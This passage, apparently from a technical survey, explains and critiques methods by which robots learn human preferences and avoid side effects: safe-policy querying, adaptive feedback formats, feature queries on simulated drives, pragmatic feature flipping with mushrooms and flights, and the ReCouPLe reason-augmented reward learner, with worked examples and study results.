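The 2018 method measures regret as improvement on a safe plan that the robot already has. Often there is no such plan, because every route to the goal changes some feature that the robot doesn't know it may change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it tells the owner that it can't do the job safely. The robot starts with an estimated probability that each feature is free to change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

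In an example adapted from theirs, two routes lead to a switch and both go through a garden gate. One also crosses a rug, and the other involves moving a box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the gate is free and a 60% chance each for the rug and the box. Asking about the gate first takes 1.7 questions on average. Half the time the gate is locked, and one answer rules out both routes. Otherwise the robot asks about the rug and, in the 40% of cases where the rug is locked, about the box, which makes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4). The more obvious strategy, picking the route most likely to be allowed and asking first about its most promising feature, the rug, takes 2.24 questions on average.

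Finding the best sequence of questions exactly becomes very slow as the number of features grows, so Zhang and colleagues use a quicker score. It looks at the routes, and at the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were locked. Here those sets are the gate alone, and the rug and box together. The score is

P(free) × (share of blocking sets that include the feature) + P(locked) × (share of routes that include the feature)

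The first part of the score measures progress towards proving that a safe route exists, and the second measures progress towards proving that none does. The gate scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug and the box score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the gate.

The score can be misleading when permission is unlikely. If the gate is free with 90% probability and the rug and the box with only 10% each, the gate still scores highest, and starting there takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the rug and then the box takes 2.09, because a safe route exists only 17% of the time and these two questions can rule out both routes. A slower version of the score that accounts for the chance of a safe route avoids this mistake.

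Simulations published in 2020 used 6 by 6 floors with 10 to 14 carpets. Both scores needed nearly as few questions as the exact method, which took about 41 seconds to choose each question with 14 carpets. On a larger floor with 40 carpets, where Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the exact method, the slower score came closest to a robot that knew all the answers in advance. Again, no people took part, and the robot started with the true probability for each carpet, which a robot in an unfamiliar house would have to guess.

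### Choosing the kind of feedback

Later work let the robot choose how to ask. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) proposed this in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and then developed it into the learned penalty for the vase world. They object to robots that ask only at random or along the shortest path to the goal, because what those robots learn about people's objections may be wrong elsewhere. Their robot tries to learn a model of harm for the whole house, while the robot of Zhang and colleagues tries only to finish its present task.

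The method works in rounds. It groups the squares of the floor by their features, so that all squares with a vase on hard floor form one group, and asks about a few squares from each. Then it compares the answers with what its model predicted before it received them. A model that has already learned from the answers will usually match them, so a later comparison would hide its earlier errors. Groups where the model was badly wrong get more of the next round's questions, though every group gets at least one.

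The robot then picks a format. It scores each one on effort, the chance of an answer and how informative the format has been. It then adds a bonus of roughly √(log t / n), where t is the round number and n is how often the robot has received feedback in that format. In round 10, the bonus is about 1.5 for a format the person has used once and 0.7 for one she has used five times, so the robot keeps trying formats she has rarely used.

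Besides giving approvals and rankings, a person can give corrections by watching the robot and stepping in when it does something unacceptable. In the 2024 simulations, corrections alone prevented side effects with fewer answers than the other formats, but they need constant supervision. Approvals took many more answers. Combining formats generally helped, although the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task and after them in the vase world.

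Corrections also bring back the problem of misplaced disapproval. When the owner steers the robot east to save a vase to the north, the robot marks moving north, south or west from that square as unacceptable, although she objected only to north. Its classifier then generalises from those labels. A robot that asks "May I move this box?" avoids that risk, but it learns only whether it may move that box.

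Avoiding harm made the trips longer. In the vase world, the average cost was 36 for a robot that had learned nothing, 54 for one that knew the true penalties, and 63 for the one that chose its own questions. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't substantially affect the task. That is a generous reading of a 75% increase, although most of the increase comes from avoiding vases at all. The rest suggests that the robot was also avoiding some things it didn't need to.

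The method assumed that feedback was immediate and accurate. In February 2026, Anand, Saisubramanian and three co-authors published a version they had tested with people instead of a program. Twelve participants gave feedback to an agent in a simulated grid, and thirty worked with a robot arm that had to move objects without hitting others. They report that choosing the feedback format adaptively produced informative feedback in line with what users wanted and sped up learning. They also studied how being questioned affected people's trust in the robot.

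## Asking which feature decided a comparison

A robot can show its owner two things it might do, ask which she prefers, and then ask why. This lets her see what the robot would do, whereas a question like "May I move this box?" asks her to judge a feature without seeing what the robot would do with her permission. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried this approach with a simulated self-driving car. They showed a person two short drives through the same traffic and asked which was better, and then which feature was most responsible for her preference. One reason not to ask for demonstrations of good driving was that earlier work by the same group had found that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one.

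### Two answers about one pair of drives

Basu and colleagues describe each drive by seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, how well the car's heading lines up with the road, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane, and not driving backwards. The reward for a drive is the sum of the seven features, each multiplied by a weight. The learner can measure the features but has to find out the weights.

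It interprets the comparison with the usual noisy-choice formula. For the feature answer, it assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the gap between the two drives:

P(names feature f) = exp(β′ × |w_f × d_f|) / sum over all seven features i of exp(β′ × |w_i × d_i|)

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, d_f is how much the two drives differ in it, and β′ is a second rationality parameter, for how reliably the person names the right feature. A feature can decide the choice because she cares about it a lot or because the drives differ in it a lot. (The paper first prints the formula with signed weights, so that somebody who hates speeding would rarely name speed. When it fits β′ to people's answers, it uses the size of the product, as here.)

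Suppose drive A stays one unit further from the car ahead than drive B and one unit closer to the centre of its lane, and the other five features are equal. The learner thinks it equally likely that the person cares only about distance or only about the lane, with a weight of 1 in each case. Both possibilities predict equally strongly that she prefers A, so the learner can't tell which is true from her choice of A, just as with the broken red vase. She is then asked which feature decided her choice, and she names distance. With β′ = 2.5, a person who cares only about distance gives that answer 67% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a person who cares only about the lane. Her answer therefore moves the odds from even to about 12 to 1 in favour of distance, a probability of 92%.

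The formula is pessimistic in giving about a 27% chance that the person will name one of the five features that don't differ at all, since few people would do that.

To update on both answers, the learner multiplies the probability of each weighting by

P(prefers A and names f) = P(prefers A) × P(names f)

This treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known. Basu and colleagues chose this so that somebody who picks the wrong drive by mistake can still tell the learner what matters to her. They mention a stricter version, in which a feature is a plausible answer only if it favours the drive she picked.

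If two drives differ only in distance to the car in front, asking a person which feature decided their choice is nearly pointless, because distance is the only sensible answer. Feature queries are therefore most useful when it is hard to build options that differ in only one feature. Driving is one example, since a car that goes faster also tends to get closer to the one in front.

### Choosing which pair to show

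The learner picks the pair that it expects to remove the most "volume", meaning probability spread over the possible weightings. If a weighting gave the person's answer only a 10% chance, it loses 90% of its probability before the learner rescales the total. Averaged over weightings and possible answers, the score for a pair comes to

expected volume removed = sum over all answers a of p(a) × (1 − p(a))

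where p(a) is the chance that the learner currently gives to answer a. If the learner is sure what the person will say, the score is 0. If it thinks A and B equally likely in a plain comparison, the score is 1/2. Adding the feature question makes 14 possible answers, two drives times seven features, and the highest possible score rises to 13/14.

A year later, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this rule has a flaw. Two identical drives get the best possible score in a plain comparison, because the person has to guess and the learner can't predict her answer. The same is true of the two-part question, since all 14 answers are equally likely under the formulas above when the drives are identical.

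Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. Two identical drives score zero (1 bit minus 1 bit), while a pair scores a full bit if half the remaining weightings firmly predict A and half firmly predict B. In their 2019 study, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and the two options in several of the volume-removal pairs looked the same to them.

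### What the simulations found

Basu and colleagues (2018) first tested their method on simulated people, using 20 sets of true weights and 0 to 40 questions. The learner selected its questions from a pool of 7,000 pairs of drives, built from the best possible drives for 19 plausible driving styles in 40 traffic situations. They measured the probability the learner assigned to the true weights, the probability it assigned to all weights close to them, how similar its best guess was to the true weights, and how much reward a car would lose by driving according to that guess.

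When the simulated people never made mistakes, the learner that also asked about features did better on all four measures. The evidence was strongest for the probability of the true weights and weakest for the similarity of the best guess. Some gain was to be expected, because a comparison can supply at most 1 bit of information and a choice among seven features up to 2.8 more. But Basu and colleagues counted each two-part question as one, so 20 questions took 40 answers, and they didn't test whether 40 plain comparisons would have taught the learner as much.

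They then had the simulated people make mistakes and repeated each condition 100 times. The two-part question again did better on all four measures. This result is harder to interpret because the reliability of the comparisons also differed between the two methods, and the paper's labels leave it unclear which method had the more reliable people. Another test isolated the effect of the feature answers better by keeping the comparisons free of error and varying only how reliably people named the feature. Performance ranged from the level of plain comparisons, when the feature answers were random, to the level reached with error-free answers.

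### Why the comparisons became more reliable

To choose realistic error rates, Basu and colleagues had run a pilot with a few real people. They estimated each person's true weights, asked questions, and fitted the β that best explained the comparisons. β was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when they also answered the feature question. The difference surprised the researchers. If two drives' rewards differ by 0.5, a person with a β of 1.6 picks the better one 69% of the time, and a person with a β of 5.65 picks it 94% of the time.

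They suggest that the difference came from the pairs. The algorithm with feature questions chose pairs that differed in very few features, because feature answers are more useful for such pairs, and these pairs may also be easier to compare. If so, this favors one-feature contrasts, where only one feature differs.

But the pilot changed two things at once, since people with the feature question both saw different pairs and had to think about their reasons. Most of them believed that the thinking helped. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average rating was 6.0 for the statement that feature queries had improved their ability to compare.

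The fitted β could also have risen without any improvement in accuracy. The differences within pairs chosen with feature questions were few and small overall, as a rule that favours near-identical drives would tend to produce. Since β multiplies the gap in reward, a person who picks the better drive nine times in ten gets a fitted β of 1.6 if the gap is always 1.37, and 5.65 if it is always 0.39. If people judge small gaps nearly as well as large ones, fitting β to pairs with small gaps will make them look more rational than they are.

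In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 3,320 Dutch adults into five groups and asked them to choose between two imagined states of health, 21 times. Each state had five attributes, such as mobility and pain. The question was the same for every group, but in some groups the two states always matched on three attributes. This alone raised consistency, their counterpart to β, by 33%. People also reported that choosing was easier, and about 10% gave up instead of 14%. Matching three attributes and highlighting the ones that differed raised consistency by 64% compared with the plain version.

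Having fewer differences helps, though by much less than the pilot would suggest. If people get a choice right 75% of the time, a 33% rise in β would bring that to 81%, and the jump from 1.6 to 5.65 would bring it to 98%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because judging health states is very different from judging driving, and Jonker's pairs still differed in up to two attributes.

Limited attention may be part of the reason. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* found that people considered only two of the five attributes on average when all five could differ, three when some were equal, and four when the design also used colour coding. Somebody who ignores three attributes still answers based on the other two, but a learner that assumes she weighed all five will misinterpret her answers. Jonker and colleagues also note that a pair with fewer differences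 carries less information, and they suspect that the best number of equal attributes lies between none and the three they used.

Bıyık and colleagues designed their method to favor questions in which the two options differ mainly in one feature. It gives each question a penalty, which is lowest when the difference in one feature exceeds the difference in every other feature by the widest margin. They tested this penalty only on simulated people, so their results don't show whether real people find such questions easier.

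Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, come closer to separating the two explanations for the pilot. Their robot arm first infers which features a person's demonstrations taught it poorly. It then chooses pairs to resolve its uncertainty about those features and, before the person compares them, tells her which features to focus on. In a user study, the better choice of pairs and the explanation each improved how well the robot recovered the person's reward, and each made the other more effective. Both the pair and the person's attention therefore seem to matter, although the robot told people what to attend to and did not ask them what had decided their choice.

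The method also relies on people following the instruction. If the robot asks a person to focus on its distance from her, the method assumes that no other feature affects her answer. The formula therefore doesn't favor keeping the other features equal, and if she can't help noticing a tilting coffee cup, her answer will mislead the robot about distance.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

Naming a feature is harder than choosing a drive, so Basu and colleagues also let people skip the feature question. The learner then used only the comparison. They assumed that a person skips when no feature stands out, which in practice meant that her chance of naming each of the seven lay between about 8% and 21%. For one set of true weights, averaged over 100 repetitions, the results after 40 questions were:

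| Feature question | Probability of the true weights | Probability of all weights close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| May skip | 0.016 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| May skip, and the learner plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping helped because it kept out answers that were mostly guesses. But when the learner accounted for the likelihood of a skip when choosing questions, it learned about as slowly as if it had asked no feature questions, even though its model of people was more accurate. Basu and colleagues suspect that the volume-removal rule works badly with this model. The ceilings on the score may be part of the problem. A question that the person will probably skip has only two possible answers and can score at most 1/2, so the rule chooses a question with 14 possible answers instead, even if the comparison alone would have been very informative.

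Planning for uncertain answers can help. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option to the comparison and modeled it as more likely the closer the two rewards were. In simulation, the option reduced wrong answers and improved volume removal, since identical drives no longer got the top score. Their learner also treated that answer as evidence that the person valued the two drives about equally, whereas the 2018 study's learner used only the accompanying comparison when a person skipped the feature question. A household robot would do well to offer both "I don't mind either way" and "I mind, but I can't say why," since they call for different next questions.

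### The study with real drivers

Basu and colleagues then recruited ten students, each with at least a year's driving experience. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 two-part questions, and could skip questions. The learner built one reward from each set of answers, and the students watched cars using each reward drive in 10 new traffic situations. They chose the car trained with the two-part questions 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it did what they wanted, whether it did what they expected, whether they would like to ride in it, and whether it balanced safety and efficiency well.

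The result is encouraging but rests on ten students and about a hundred choices, which were not independent. We also can't tell which part of the method helped, because the two learners again differed in both the questions and the pairs. The students didn't seem to mind the extra work, and rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.9 for making the car's workings clearer. They could also understand all seven features, which Basu and colleagues note won't be true of features that a neural network has learned.

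### Whether people know what decided their choice

The method assumes that people can, more often than not, say which feature decided their answer. An influential view in psychology, going back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards.

Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people can be wrong about which feature decided a comparison. In the original one, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that they failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been the reason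 for it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are so blind. They swapped pictures on a screen in experiments with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything, and people had often noticed swaps without mentioning them. The researchers conclude that people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested. This is only partly reassuring when a robot is asking, because a person who notices the swap and explains the wrong picture anyway is giving a reason she knows to be false. The results also depended strongly on how easily people could tell the pictures apart, which is another argument against showing people near-identical drives.

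These experiments involved a trick, so a robot that asks honestly about a choice the person really made should get more accurate answers. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people report what drove their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A panel of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* puts the usual range in earlier research at 0.40 to 0.70.

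Much of this accuracy seems to come from knowledge that only the person has. Other participants who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for judging her weights correctly, did worse than she did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. But some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations fell slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

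A robot's owner may be less accurate than the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues also asked about overall weights after 100 choices, while the driving method asks what decided a single choice. Even in their study, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance and was unrelated to how insightful people thought they were. A learner that assumes the same β′ for everyone will therefore trust some people far too much, and it can't identify them by asking people how insightful they are.

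A person who names the wrong feature can mislead the learner for a long time. Suppose she dislikes a car that drives close to others but thinks she dislikes speed, because in most of the drives she sees, the faster car is also the closer one. Each time she names speed, the learner's odds that she objects to speed rather than closeness grow about 12-fold, and after two such answers they are nearly 150 to 1. Her comparisons can't correct this while speed and closeness occur together, so the learner would have to show her two drives at the same distance from other cars but at different speeds.

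## Using the reasons people give for a preference

When someone says that distance decided her choice between two drives, she leaves six other features unmentioned, and a learner can use that omission. If a person prefers one mushroom to another and gives its colour as the reason, the learner can guess, without asking, that the mushrooms' heights made no difference to her and that she would have made the same choice with the heights exchanged. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a learner around this guess in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. In the study of language, "pragmatic" refers to what listeners work out from a speaker's choice of words, including what she could have said and didn't.

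### Three answers about two mushrooms

In their main example, a person picks mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Each feature has three possible values and, as with the drives, the reward is a weighted sum over the features. The learner shows her two mushrooms and can ask which one she prefers overall, which one she prefers on each feature alone ("Do you prefer the colour of A or of B?"), and which features mattered, a question she answers in her own words.

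The first two kinds of answer go into one loss, a number that measures how badly the learner's current weights fit the answers. Training makes it as small as possible:

total loss = (1 − m) × comparison loss + m × feature loss

Each part adds up −log P over the answers, where P is the probability that the noisy-choice formula, with its rationality parameter fixed at 1, gives to what she actually said. The comparison loss uses the reward of the whole mushroom, and the feature loss uses the reward of one feature at a time. The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature answers count, and 0.5 worked best. (Peng and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with reliability.)

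Suppose she prefers a short green mushroom to a tall brown one, and says that she likes green better than brown. One candidate reward gives 2 points for being short and ignores colour. Another gives 2 points for being green and ignores height. Both assign her choice an 88% probability, so both have a comparison loss of 0.13. But the first assigns her colour answer a 50% probability, for a feature loss of 0.69, while the second assigns it 88%, for a feature loss of 0.13. With m at 0.5, and counting only the colour question, the total loss is 0.41 for the first and 0.13 for the second, so training moves towards the second.

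Peng and colleagues define a feature answer so that it always favours one of the two mushrooms, even if the picker doesn't care about that feature. Her description of what mattered can keep the learner from mistaking a forced answer for a real preference.

### Flipping the features she did not mention

Peng and colleagues illustrate the flipping step with mushrooms that have two features, the first of which might be the amount of poison. A person prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and says she chose it because of the amount of poison. The learner then swaps the values of the second feature and records that she would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1).

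Let p be the part of the reward gap that comes from poison and u the part that comes from the unmentioned feature, both counted in favour of the mushroom she chose. The original pair has a gap of p + u, and the flipped pair has a gap of p − u. The learner predicts both answers correctly whenever p is larger than the absolute value of u, but for any given p the sum of the two losses is smallest when u is zero. With p = 2, for example, the sum is 0.36 when u = 1 and 0.25 when u = 0. Training on both pairs therefore pulls the weight of the unmentioned feature towards zero.

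The number of invented pairs grows quickly with the number of differing features the person doesn't mention. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions one, the learner can swap any combination of the other five, which makes 31 new pairs from a single answer.

She didn't mention height, which could mean that height never matters to her, or only that it didn't matter between these two mushrooms. If it never matters, the learner could give the mushrooms any heights. Peng and colleagues chose the second reading, which they call more cautious, and swapped only values that occurred in the pair. Even so, the method bases 31 guesses about her answers on one statement.

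### Tests with mushrooms and flights

In their 2024 simulations, Peng and colleagues compared four learners on rewards that depended on all six features, on three, or on one. The learner that used both the feature answers and the flipped pairs needed the fewest examples to find an accurate reward. The learner that used only comparisons was the slowest, and those with just one of the two additions fell in between. The lead was largest when only one feature mattered, which is where flipping should help most because the other five features are irrelevant. The simulated person also named every relevant feature, so any feature they left out was irrelevant to them.

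A second test used descriptions that real people had written while playing a flight-booking game, such as "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad". Each flight had eight features, and GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features that mattered to the writer. Across 20 sets of preferences, the full method again needed fewer examples than comparisons alone.

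Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, one also answered the feature questions, and one also described in words what mattered. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of answer, and the model that also had descriptions did best, especially when few features mattered.

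Writing descriptions didn't seem to be a burden either. Compared with the comparison group, the group that only answered feature questions found it harder to express their preferences (p = 0.02), felt more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The group that also wrote descriptions didn't differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). Peng and colleagues conclude that saying what matters is more natural than judging every feature, but they also report that the group that wrote descriptions judged the features too. That group did more work than the one that only answered feature questions, yet found it easier. With 12 people in a group, some of this is probably chance, and a test that small could easily miss a real increase in effort.

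The study shows that people can write usable descriptions of a preference laid out in front of them. Its larger gap is that it can't show how much they leave out when the preference is their own. The participants had no preferences of their own about these mushrooms. The researchers taught them to read a reward function, gave them six to refer to, and asked them to answer accordingly. Participants who could see that smell didn't affect the reward had no reason to mention it.

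### When silence is not indifference

People leave features unmentioned for many reasons. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), the source of the flight descriptions, gives the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. She may well prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal, but JetBlue mattered more this time. A learner that flips the unmentioned features would swap the two flights' prices, record the same choice and push the weight of price towards zero.

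Many of the 2,568 messages in that game were partial in this way. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight but reveals far from all of the person's taste. Lin and colleagues' model assumes that people write each message partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general. Its estimate of the person's price preference therefore stays uncertain after the JetBlue request. In 2022 it was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated messages only as descriptions of which flight to book.

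Even a person who correctly names the most important feature can mislead the learner. Suppose she chose one mushroom over another, and its mildness was worth 3 points to her, its colour 2 and its smell 2, but she mentions only mildness. If the learner swaps either the colours or the smells of the two mushrooms, the gap is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 and she would still choose the same one. If it swaps both, the gap is 3 − 4 = −1 and she would choose the other. Only one of the three invented answers is false, but the two true ones still teach the learner that she doesn't care about colour or smell. The feature answers give some protection, because she would have said that she preferred the colour of the mushroom she chose. A learner that has only her choice and her description lacks this check.

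Other fields use the same shortcut. *ER-Test* (2022) describes training data for text classifiers in which people mark the words that support a label, and every unmarked word is treated as unimportant.

Reading meaning into an omission makes sense if the person is teaching, because a good teacher mentions whatever matters. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the person isn't teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. Someone teaching the robot would have walked on the grass to show that this was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is probably forbidden. But someone who is just going home might take the pavement even if the grass were allowed.

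A robot can mistakenly take a teacher literally, or mistakenly treat an ordinary person as a teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake never turns out better than the first in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. A teacher, who adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, does at least as well with it as an ordinary person does. The literal robot is also by definition the best partner for an ordinary person, so a robot that expects teaching does no better with that person.

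Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had steered through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some just to score points and some knowing that a learner would study their route. As the proof predicts, the worst results came from robots designed to learn from teaching when the person wasn't teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary a good deal in how much they teach. The participants showed routes rather than giving reasons, but the proof also applies to reasons, and it counts against flipping features by default.

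How a learner treats features that nobody has mentioned matters more for side effects than for mushrooms. The question-asking robot of Zhang and colleagues treats such features as locked, which can make it slow. A robot that takes silence as indifference will treat them as free, and may break the lamp of an owner who complained only about the vase. A learner could test its assumption by showing the person two options that differ only in a feature she left out, such as two mushrooms with different smells.

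### Reasons without a list of features

Flipping needs a list of features whose values the learner can exchange. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging values is hard with text, where nobody can simply swap the toxicity of two passages, and it is just as hard with a video of a robot arm. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) propose ReCouPLe, a method that doesn't need such a list. A person compares two trajectories (recordings of what the robot observed and did) and gives the reason for her preference in a sentence such as "the cube is larger".

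A language model turns the sentence giving the reason into a vector ψ, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model also turns the task description into a vector θ. A second network, the only part that training changes, turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. The reward is the product φ · θ, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

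ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ

φ_across = φ − φ_along

The reward splits in the same way, into φ_along · θ and φ_across · θ.

Suppose the reason is (1, 0), the task is (0.8, 0.6), and the network has given trajectory A the vector (3, 3) and trajectory B the vector (1, 1). The part of A along the reason is (3, 0), which adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to A's score, and the part perpendicular to it is (0, 3), which adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For B, the same parts add 0.8 and 0.6. A therefore leads by 2.8, with 1.6 from the part along the reason and 1.2 from the perpendicular part. The noisy-choice formula turns this lead into a 94% chance that the person prefers A.

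Suppose the part along the reason reflects the cube's size and the part across it reflects the cube's colour. As long as the larger cube is always red, the prediction is excellent. When the larger cube is blue, the 1.2 from colour changes sign, the lead shrinks to 0.4, and the prediction drops to 60%.

### The strict and the loose constraint

Training has to prevent the part across the reason from accounting for the preference. One term in ReCouPLe's loss trains the reward along the reason to predict the person's choice by itself, which it does with 83% probability in the example. Another term caps the reward along the reason at a set share of the total, so that the network doesn't encode everything it has learned in that one direction. The remaining term restrains the part across the reason and has two versions.

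The strict version, EC (for "equality constraint"), penalises any difference in the value the learner gives the two trajectories once the stated reason is set aside. The penalty is the square of that difference, here 1.2² = 1.44, and it is zero only when the two values are equal, so that the preferred trajectory's whole lead comes from the stated reason. EC therefore treats every pair as a one-feature contrast. Even if the trajectories differ in colour, speed or smoothness, the learner has to value them as if they differed only in what the person named.

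The loose version, IC (for "inequality constraint"), allows other differences as long as the stated reason outweighs them. Its loss has two terms. If a is the lead along the reason and c the lead across it, the first term is the loss for a pair with a lead of a − c, and the second is the loss for a pair with a lead of a + c. These correspond to the flipped pair and the original pair in the mushroom example, where p and u play the roles of a and c. The loose version therefore does to a vector what Peng's method does to a list when it flips all the unmentioned features at once.

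The two versions give very different losses once the stated reason has a clear lead. If a is 6 and c is 4, the loss under the loose version is only 0.13, so training can gain little by reducing c. The loss under the strict version is still 16.

### Cubes that swap colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator where a robot arm faced one large and one small cube, and the preferred trajectory always handled the larger one. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick a cube up and always blue when it had to place one in a bin, so colour matched size perfectly within each task. Each task had 1,000 pairs of trajectories, and the reason given was always that the cube is larger. The researchers then swapped the colours for the test and measured how often the learned reward ranked the better trajectory higher. Guessing would score 0.50. Before the swap, every learner scored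 at least 0.94 on both tasks.

| Learner | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Both tasks, with the reason as an extra score | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ReCouPLe, strict, reasons on a quarter of pairs | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The main comparison, 0.54 without reasons and 0.82 with them, slightly overstates the benefit of reasons, because the learner that scored 0.54 saw only one task, while the one that scored 0.82 saw two. A learner that saw the same two tasks without reasons scored 0.60.

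The second task also matters because the network that encodes trajectories starts out with no connection between the word "larger" and the measurements of a cube. Trained on picking alone, it could represent redness along the direction of the reason and satisfy every term of the loss. The placing task rules that out, because the larger cube there is blue and the reason is the same. The two tasks together therefore already separated size from colour, and the reason added the information that one feature had decided the preference in both. Hwang and colleagues ran every learner with reasons on at least two tasks, so their results don't show how much a reason would help if no other task separated the features.

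The learner in the third row adapts Peng's method to a setting without a feature list. It learns to give the preferred trajectory a higher score along the reason but doesn't constrain the rest of the vector, and it barely improves on having no reasons. Removing the constraint from ReCouPLe similarly lowers average accuracy after the swap, from 0.87 to 0.73. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from making the learner assume that only the stated reason, such as size, mattered, since telling it the reason without that assumption helped little.

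That assumption was true here, since the paired trajectories differed in little apart from which cube the robot handled. Doubling the pairs to 2,000 per task raised the strict version's score on picking to 0.91, while the learner without reasons reached 0.69. Rewording the reason in 16 ways ("cube is bigger", "smaller cube is not picked") raised the score from 0.82 to 0.87. With four tasks the advantage shrank. The score for picking was 0.77 with reasons and 0.71 without, and on a pulling task the strict version scored 0.86, below the 0.91 reached without reasons. Four tasks already supply more contrasts, so the reasons add less.

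The effect was larger when the learner worked from camera images instead of exact measurements. When trained on picking and pushing without reasons, it scored 0.17 on picking after the swap, far below chance, because it chose the cube of the familiar colour. The strict version scored 0.71 with these two tasks and 0.96 with four.

### Backgrounds that swap, and reasons that vary

Another test used two pushing tasks in which the robot had to move a puck to a goal, in one of them past a wall. The good trajectories in the first task had a blue background and the poor ones a grey background, and the wall task had the colours the other way round. The trajectories also varied in many ways that counted, such as how soon the robot touched the puck and how firmly it gripped it. The reasons varied with them, with four for the first task and five for the wall task. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds,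 the results were:

| Learner | Push | Push past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 0.233 | 0.113 |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 0.367 | 0.227 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.713 | 0.760 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 0.793 | 0.900 |

The loose version did better this time. A person may prefer a trajectory because it "pushes puck closer to goal", but that trajectory may also have a better or worse grip, which is part of the true reward. The strict version removes any credit for grip whenever the stated reason is something else. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons govern the preferences and little else varies, and the loose version when many reasons could apply. Choosing a version for a learner in somebody's house would require knowing in advance which case applies.

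In all of these tests, a program, not a person, chose the better trajectory and gave the reason. For the cubes it always gave the same reason. For the pushing tasks it calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the better trajectory's lead, then drew a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely. If a better grip added 2 points and an earlier touch added 1, it cited the grip 73% of the time. This is nearly the formula that Basu and colleagues used for drivers who name a feature, and it allows for a person who sometimes cites a lesser reason. It does not allow for someone who makes up a reason afterwards, or who names speed when she minded closeness. Such a mistake would be harmful under the strict version, which credits the feature she named and also withdraws credit from the one she cared about.

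Hwang and colleagues list the reliability and cost of reasons among the method's limitations, and suggest that a learner should ask for them only where they would be most informative. This looks practical, because extra reasons may add very little. Accuracy on picking was 0.78 with reasons on a quarter of the pairs and 0.77 with reasons on half.

### Instructions and demonstrations

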